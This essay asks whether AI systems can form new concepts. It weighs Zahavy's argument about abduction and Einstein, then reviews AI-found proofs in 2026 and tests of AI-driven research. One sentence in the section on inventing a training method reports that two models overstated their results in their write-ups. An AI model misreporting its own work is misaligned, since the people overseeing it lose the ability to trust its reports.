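The philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished deduction, induction and abduction by what they start from. One example uses the rule that rain makes the street wet. Someone who knows the rule and sees rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has often seen rain followed by wet streets can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and sees a wet street can infer by abduction that it has rained. This explanation could be wrong, since a burst pipe would also make the street wet.

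Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing a new rule that explains a surprising result, and the argument depends on this extension. A language model can easily guess that it has rained, but the equivalence principle is a new rule, and a model that is good at the first kind of guess could still be bad at inventing rules.

### How much the evidence called for a new theory

Zahavy claims that Newton's law was so accurate that training a system to reduce its prediction errors would not have pushed it towards a new theory. Mercury's orbit did not fit the law, but astronomers explained the discrepancy by proposing an unseen planet called Vulcan. The best-known confirmation of general relativity, the bending of starlight by the sun, was observed only after Einstein had finished the theory.

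Still, Mercury's unexplained drift of about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) was a solid result that astronomers had known about for decades. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists it among the evidence Einstein started from. The anomaly also helped him reject an earlier draft of his theory, even if it didn't suggest the final one. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 draft gave the wrong result for Mercury, and in November he was thrilled that the new equations gave the right one.

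The trouble is that one number can support many theories. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would come out right if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This changes the drift by π × 0.00000016 radians per orbit, and over the 415 orbits in a century that adds up to 43 arcseconds. General relativity gives

drift per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

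where M is the sun's mass, and a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit. This also comes to 43 arcseconds, but every number in it was known from other evidence. Hall's version changed a value within the old frame, and he chose the value to fit. A learner trained only on planetary positions would very likely have done something similar, so this part of Zahavy's argument seems right.

However, a physicist in 1911 had much more evidence than planetary positions. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass had been measured far more precisely than anything about Mercury, and Newton's theory didn't explain it. A language model's training texts would have covered both, along with the theories of light and electricity. Zahavy's point that Newton's errors were close to zero applies less clearly to a model asked to look for unexplained coincidences than to a network that predicts orbits.

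### Where new axioms can come from

Newton's law of gravity and special relativity also can't both be exactly true, and noticing this takes no new measurement. Newton's force depends on the distance between two bodies at a single moment and acts instantly, however far apart they are. But in special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment.

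Zahavy accepts that a language model could find such a contradiction in the literature, much as it finds a bug in a program, but correctly replies that finding the error is different from knowing the fix. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also removed the conflict, with a theory of gravity published in 1912 and revised in 1913. His theory was simpler than Einstein's, but it predicted that Mercury's orbit would drift in the wrong direction. The contradiction showed that a new theory was needed but not which one, and Mercury's orbit could then help physicists choose between the candidates.

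This suggests a response to the claim about axioms. Nobody can deduce a theory's axioms from the theory itself, but a system could propose many sets of axioms, deduce what follows from each and discard those that contradict the evidence. Zahavy already accepts that current systems could remove mistaken assumptions by searching through subsets of them. Success then depends on whether the space that the system searches contains the right axioms, and whether the system can find them in a reasonable time.

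Programs can make at least some revisions of this kind in simple cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes four procedures modelled on past conceptual changes in science. One looks for quantities that can vary without affecting any measurement, such as an object's speed through the ether, and proposes dropping them from the theory. In a simulated system it found five candidates, but a further check showed that only one was redundant. The other four were symmetries connected to conserved quantities, so removing everything unobservable would have discarded real physics. The researchers had supplied the system's variables, which makes this far easier than inventing curved spacetime. Still, dropping a redundant quantity changes the frame, and a program can do it by following a procedure.

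### Whether language models can make the jump

Zahavy's last claim is the weakest, since the paper reports no experiments on whether language models can form new explanations. It cites older results on arithmetic, along with Vafa and colleagues' orbit predictor. That network was not trained on language, and researchers still dispute what it represents.

One of Zahavy's examples now counts against the claim. Zahavy says the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because a few pairs of grids are too little data for statistics. Language models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, perhaps partly because they were trained on similar ones, but GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of private games. Mark Humphries (2026) reports in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that its successor can research an open historical problem from start to finish, including forming hypotheses. These explanations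 use familiar concepts, so they don't show that a model could invent the equivalence principle, but they do rule out a general inability to form and test explanations as the obstacle.

Zahavy could reply that ARC lacks the physical side of Einstein's thinking. On this view, Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what a person in the elevator would feel, while a language model has only words. The paper proposes giving an AI a world model it can act on, for example by cutting the elevator's cable and watching what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes having a language model call a simulator at a few points in its reasoning.

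A simulator might help, but it is hard to see how it would supply the new idea. Newton's physics already explains what happens in the elevator, where nothing pulls on the objects and the floor accelerates towards them. A simulator that follows Newton's laws would show this correctly, without revealing that anything was missing. Einstein went further and treated the two situations as the same for all of physics, including light. A beam of light crosses a cabin three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the elevator accelerates as fast as objects fall on Earth, the floor rises by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in that time, which is less than the width of a proton. Nobody has felt light bend by that amount. Einstein inferred the bending from a principle, and a system could in theory do the same with words and equations.

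So Zahavy has identified a difficult step but hasn't shown that language models can't take it. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious claim in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and give AI examples of the first two but only a question mark for the third. Their classification covers what AI had done in physics by July 2026 and doesn't rule anything out.

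### What a failure or a success would mean

We can learn very little about large models from the existing experiments. Machina Mirabilis got 23.9 per cent on the harder school science questions, where guessing among four answers would give about 25. The questions' modern wording may explain part of this low score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in the style of an earlier century, its score rose from 32 to 36 per cent, while a modern model's fell from 66 to 54. But a model this weak at science would fail to find quantum theory whether or not language models can make Zahavy's jump, so its failure isn't evidence either way.

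Developers also can't make these models as large as modern ones, because there is less text to train them on. Levine and colleagues hope to collect a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of what Llama 3 8B was trained on, and a 1911 cutoff would leave fewer. A model trained on that amount of text could still fail because it had too little data. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, so failing the test can't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

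A success would be more exciting but also hard to interpret. If a model with a 1911 cutoff wrote down Einstein's equations, it might have derived them or copied them from a misdated journal in its training data. The researchers would need to search the data for the equations and related terms, then retrain the model without any suspicious documents. They should also publish every prompt and failed attempt. Even then, the success might depend on someone having chosen to ask about gravity rather than one of the many other open problems in physics.

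A derivation would help show whether the model worked the theory out or reproduced it from text that leaked into its training data. A model that had worked it out should be able to identify which assumptions it could drop, explain why it rejected alternatives like Nordström's, and predict what would happen to a clock near a heavy star. These answers could also have leaked, but it's less likely that all of them did.

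The test also needs problems for which the old theory was right. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit in the early nineteenth century, some people suspected Newton's law, but the cause was an unseen planet, Neptune. The same explanation failed for Mercury, which required a new theory. A model could get one of these cases right by always proposing a new theory or always proposing a hidden planet. Getting both right, each from a suitable training cutoff and without hints, would be much better evidence that a model can tell when a theory needs replacing.

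Invented worlds avoid leakage because no book describes their laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* separately tests four steps of a physicist's work: finding a regularity, stating it in a usable form, making predictions from it, and reviewing it. Unlike historical tests, this approach also works with the strongest current models. But someone has to design each world, and the designer's ideas limit how strange its physics can be.

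## New proofs and methods found by AI in 2026

A model trained only on old texts could at best rediscover a theory that people already have. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. The proofs can't have leaked into the training data because they didn't exist yet, but they could still consist entirely of concepts that mathematicians already had.

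A proof, unlike a Go network, consists of explicit statements, so people can search it for new concepts. But the finished proof does not show how the model represented the problem while working on it.

### Results, combinations, objects and frameworks

Sixteenth-century mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree. In 1824, Niels Abel proved that no such formula exists for the general fifth-degree equation. Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, explained why. He assigned each equation a group, the set of ways to swap its solutions without disturbing the algebraic relations between them. He then showed that the group's structure determines whether a formula exists. Joseph Liouville published Galois's papers in 1846, and Camille Jordan's treatise of 1870 made groups a standard subject.

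Abel proved a new result, and Galois introduced a new object, the group. By the late nineteenth century, others were using groups as a framework for problems far from equations. Mathematicians can also combine known tools in new ways, for instance by applying methods from number theory to a question in geometry. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a proposal for crediting human work. It lists reformulating a problem, creating concepts and organising a theory as separate contributions.

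A new result or a new combination of known methods can leave the conceptual framework unchanged. A new object changes the framework if it makes arguments easy that were hard to express without it. Its novelty doesn't depend on whether other people adopt it, since Galois's groups were just as new in 1832, before they were widely adopted, as in 1870. But adoption is good evidence that an object is useful beyond the problem it came from.

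### Points at distance one

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the standard conjecture about the answer.

A square grid of n points with spacing 1 has about 2n pairs of points at distance 1, but Erdős found a better way to use a grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, most points have 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum allows several signs and orders. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, which gives about 8n unit pairs. The prime factors of 65 are 5 and 13, which both leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying 65 by another prime of this kind, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But the available primes get larger, so each doubling requires a bigger increase in the size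 of the grid than the last. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) unit pairs.

The model disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit pairs (Computational Complexity, 2026). Natural 20's *OpenAI's internal model discovers new math* reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of neighbours per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. For Erdős's grids, the required factor grows without limit, so the new sets eventually have more unit pairs. The best known upper bound is still about n^(4/3), so the exact answer remains open.

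The new construction comes from algebraic number theory. Erdős's grid is the set of Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Each prime that splits this way gives a choice between two factors, which doubles the number of neighbours. Larger number systems allow more splitting. In a suitable system of degree 20, one small prime can split into ten pairs, which gives up to ten doublings. The integers of such a system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of the lattice onto a plane gives the points.

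Raising the degree usually makes the lattice so sparse that the gain disappears. Value the Markets' *AI Breakthrough in Mathematics* names the tools for limiting this sparseness, infinite class field towers and the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. A class field tower is a sequence of number systems, each containing the one before, in which the sparseness stays limited as the degree rises. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some of these towers never end. With an infinite tower, each doubling requires multiplying the number of points by about the same factor, which is enough to produce a fixed power of n.

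Humans contributed little to the original proof. According to Computational Complexity, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the argument, and the paper has no human authors. Other mathematicians later wrote a companion paper.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools used in the disproof as familiar, but their use on this problem as apparently new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, thinks AI has an advantage because it can try every known method and work on difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, who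 called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan calls it a real conceptual advance, built from small new abstractions and existing ideas.

Bubeck and Mullainathan could both be right. Erdős kept the number system fixed and varied the distance, while the new construction varies both. Treating a constant as a variable can change the frame of a problem, as it did with g in the law for falling objects, and the disproof gave the unit distance problem a new variable. But number theorists had already been varying number systems for more than a century. The result looks like a new combination that included a small but important reformulation.

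Several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than the disproof. A proof would have had to cover every possible arrangement of points, which usually takes new insights that mathematicians can apply elsewhere, while the disproof needed only one family of arrangements that contradict the conjecture. Still, the method used to construct that family could help with other problems where people have assumed that a grid is best.

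### No zeros above 7/8

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which thin out in an irregular way as numbers get larger. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected them to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The places where this function equals zero control how far the count of primes strays from a smooth estimate. Apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros, if none has a real part above θ, the count of primes below x is off by roughly x^θ at most. The hypothesis puts all these zeros on the line with real part 1/2, which, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the best possible control over the count.

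Until October 2026, nobody had proved this for any θ below 1. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including a 199-page proof that θ can be 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error to around 10²¹, or about 5 per cent of the count. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10¹².

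Experts have already worked through the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected any such proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one revealed hidden connections between old concepts instead of introducing new ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that the paper presenting the proof proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers. That paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

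Dunn is well placed to judge because the proof relies partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered. People may recognise their own ideas in a long argument more easily than unfamiliar ones, but experts have analysed this proof in detail rather than only checking it, which gives a much better basis for judgement. On that basis, it is the clearest case of a major problem being solved by combining known tools, with the help of a new one.

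Two solutions from the same release reuse an existing idea. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, who has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space) with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. The model's contribution was finding that Sauer's trick applied to both problems, and this kind of reuse makes an abstraction valuable.

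### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version for related functions. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, without an ordinary paper. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files passed their checks, including one by a second, independently written program.

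The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

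A polynomial has a repeated zero where both it and its derivative are zero. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace repeated zeros in an argument about ordinary primes.

Alpöge started from a toy problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and looked for a similar situation among automorphic forms. These are highly symmetric functions that carry information about numbers. Number theorists already had a construction called a theta lift, which turns one kind of automorphic form into another. In the new proof, a chain of theta lifts replaces repeated zeros, and each additional lift acts like another repeat. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million.

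The human contribution was much larger here than in the unit distance problem. Alpöge chose the problem, thought of the analogy with Stepanov's method and steered the search towards the right setting. Claude then handled a lot of theory that Alpöge had not mastered, and Alpöge is still working to understand parts of the argument.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with automorphic forms. Most of the mathematics it drew on was therefore already in the literature. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type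 of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and on present evidence the proof supplied the connection.

Zador tried to measure this by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof fell into 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between them connected different fields, the highest share of the five proofs. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares the method to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching more moves than a person could. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics.

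The map is weak evidence for that last point because it assigns every step to an existing field, so even a proof that founded a new field would appear as a mixture of old ones. The comparison with Deep Blue also fits badly with how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. They used an analogy with a known method to work out what they needed before they had anything that could provide it, which greatly narrows a search.

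Using theta lifts as a substitute for repeated zeros is the best candidate for a new concept in these three results. It gives an old idea a meaning where it had none, and if it works on other questions about whole numbers, mathematicians may well define it as an object of its own. It is also the hardest to assess, because there isn't yet a complete proof that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of AI, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements. The guide doesn't prove any of them in full, although the Lean version proves them all.

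A shorter proof should help, and five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Lean also makes it possible to test whether a definition matters. For example, someone could count how many later steps depend on the definition that captures the substitute for repeated zeros, and measure how much longer the proof becomes when everything is written out without it. If the proof barely grows, the definition is only a label. The published checks address only whether the proof is correct.

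Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't test Zahavy's argument that language models can't find new axioms. But mathematicians usually introduce new concepts through definitions, as with groups, for which Galois needed no new axioms.

### Finding a proof and understanding it

Brian Conrad, another number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He thinks Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and he describes Alpöge's achievement as closer to discovering a book with the proof in it. The post ends with "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari later accepted the criticism that the book comparison gave Alpöge too little credit.

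Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016. Mathematicians know that the proof works but have to find the idea in it themselves, much as grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's moves without an explanation. If they succeed, they may have a concept that Claude never represented as a single thing. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine the internal model that found the proof, so evidence for a new concept in the proof is separate from evidence for one in the network.

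### Thirty-two of the top hundred problems

Three results are a small sample, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) covers many more. It ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers in a large index of mathematics mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

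| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Share resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 |

In Binder's figures, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both. These figures don't support some people's suspicion earlier in the year that language models were mainly good at finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release (78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent).

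This correction is useful, but whether a result is a proof or a counterexample doesn't determine whether it uses new concepts. The unit distance result is a disproof that introduced a new variable into the problem. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a general theorem about infinitely many zeros, and Quanta Magazine reports no new concepts in its proof. Nobody has sorted the 95 results in the table by the four kinds of novelty, which would take experts in dozens of fields.

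The ranking also excludes most conceptual work by design, because a problem can be listed only if people can already state it and have given it a name that appears in abstracts. In 1825, many people could have listed the equation of the fifth degree as an open problem, but no one could have listed "invent groups". Some listed problems may be impossible to solve without a new concept, and the number of those solved is indirect evidence that a system can do conceptual work. But even if a system resolved all 300 problems, it would still be unclear whether it can find questions that nobody has thought to ask.

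Judging by Binder's cost estimates, many of the problems may have been within reach of known tools. For nine solved problems with usable data, the computing for the successful solution cost about $110 on average. This average excludes outliers such as a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which cost about $2.7 million. It seems unlikely that $110 of computing would be enough to develop a whole new theory, but Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain, and they exclude failed attempts and the cost of training the model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model solved, in full or in part, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it received, so it failed on more than nine in ten.

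### Inventing a training method

AI systems have done much worse at inventing methods for training AI models. The research group Epoch AI tested this in October. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the models had to find an improvement comparable to Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. The method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

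Among the earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 per cent of the human method's gain after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't match the human method, even though their training had included information about it, which gave them an unfair advantage. The full report (Owen, 2026) answers "No" to the question in its title.

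The test measures end-to-end research well, but it is weaker evidence about new concepts than it may seem. As its name suggests, the human method combines self-distillation with policy optimisation, and both were familiar ideas. Finding it probably meant combining known tools, which the proofs of 2026 show models can do extremely well in mathematics. The comparison also favours the human researchers, because Epoch chose a method that had worked from all the projects people tried that year, many of which presumably failed. A single human team with a fixed budget might not have found the method either, and one method is a very small sample.

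A more likely explanation for the gap is that training methods take much longer to test than steps in a proof. A model working on a proof can check each step with very little compute and detect an error immediately. Testing a training method requires an experiment that takes hours and returns a noisy number, so a model can't try thousands of ideas and has to judge in advance which ones are promising.

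Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports the claim that a gap exists. Six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Showing that the gap is growing would require the same comparison at several dates. Epoch's training test fits the claim only partly, because the gain from a training method can be measured objectively, even though measuring it is expensive.

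Creating a concept is more open-ended. A definition can't be true or false, and its value depends on how much it simplifies later work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) gives the example of a theorem that is "shockingly easy to prove" once someone has set up the preliminaries correctly. The preliminaries are even easier, so nearly all the difficulty was in knowing what to set up. Training that rewards a model for finished proofs rewards good definitions only when they help with the proof at hand. That could still be enough to produce some good definitions, as the chain of theta lifts may show, but it does little to encourage definitions that would only help with other people's problems.

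### How long it takes to judge a concept

Someone who thinks the 2026 proofs contain new concepts can reply that it is far too early to expect others to have adopted them. Galois's papers went unpublished for 14 years, and Jordan's treatise came 24 years after that. In 1833 almost no mathematicians used groups, but it would have been wrong to conclude that Galois had introduced no new concept.

People may also adopt these concepts slowly for reasons unrelated to their quality. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since the 1970s that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because hundreds of dense manuscripts compete for a fixed supply of human attention. DeMillo and Lipton underrate computer checking, which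 can find errors that people used to have to find by reading. But they are probably right about attention. If a good definition is on page 140 of a manuscript that nobody has time to read, its absence from later papers is not evidence against it.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) is more optimistic. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results, if and when they understand them, but notes that people could also leave it to AI to understand and apply them. Adoption might then take weeks instead of decades, and the sign of it would be later AI proofs that reuse a definition from an earlier one.

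Other papers have begun to reuse this work, but mostly its results rather than its methods. Within four days of OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues found one follow-up paper to the quasi-Riemann proof, and four other papers in the release cite the proof. An author can cite the theorem that there are no zeros above 7/8 without using any of its proof. Sawin's improvement of the unit distance exponent does build on the earlier construction, but it addresses the same problem.

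The reply about time is fair in December 2026, but it won't always be. The claim would gain support if mathematicians used chains of theta lifts to replace repeated zeros in problems unrelated to the zeta function, or taught the substitute to students before showing them the proof it came from. It would lose support if simpler proofs of the Riemann hypothesis didn't use the substitute. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly, so this evidence could come well before anyone writes the textbook.
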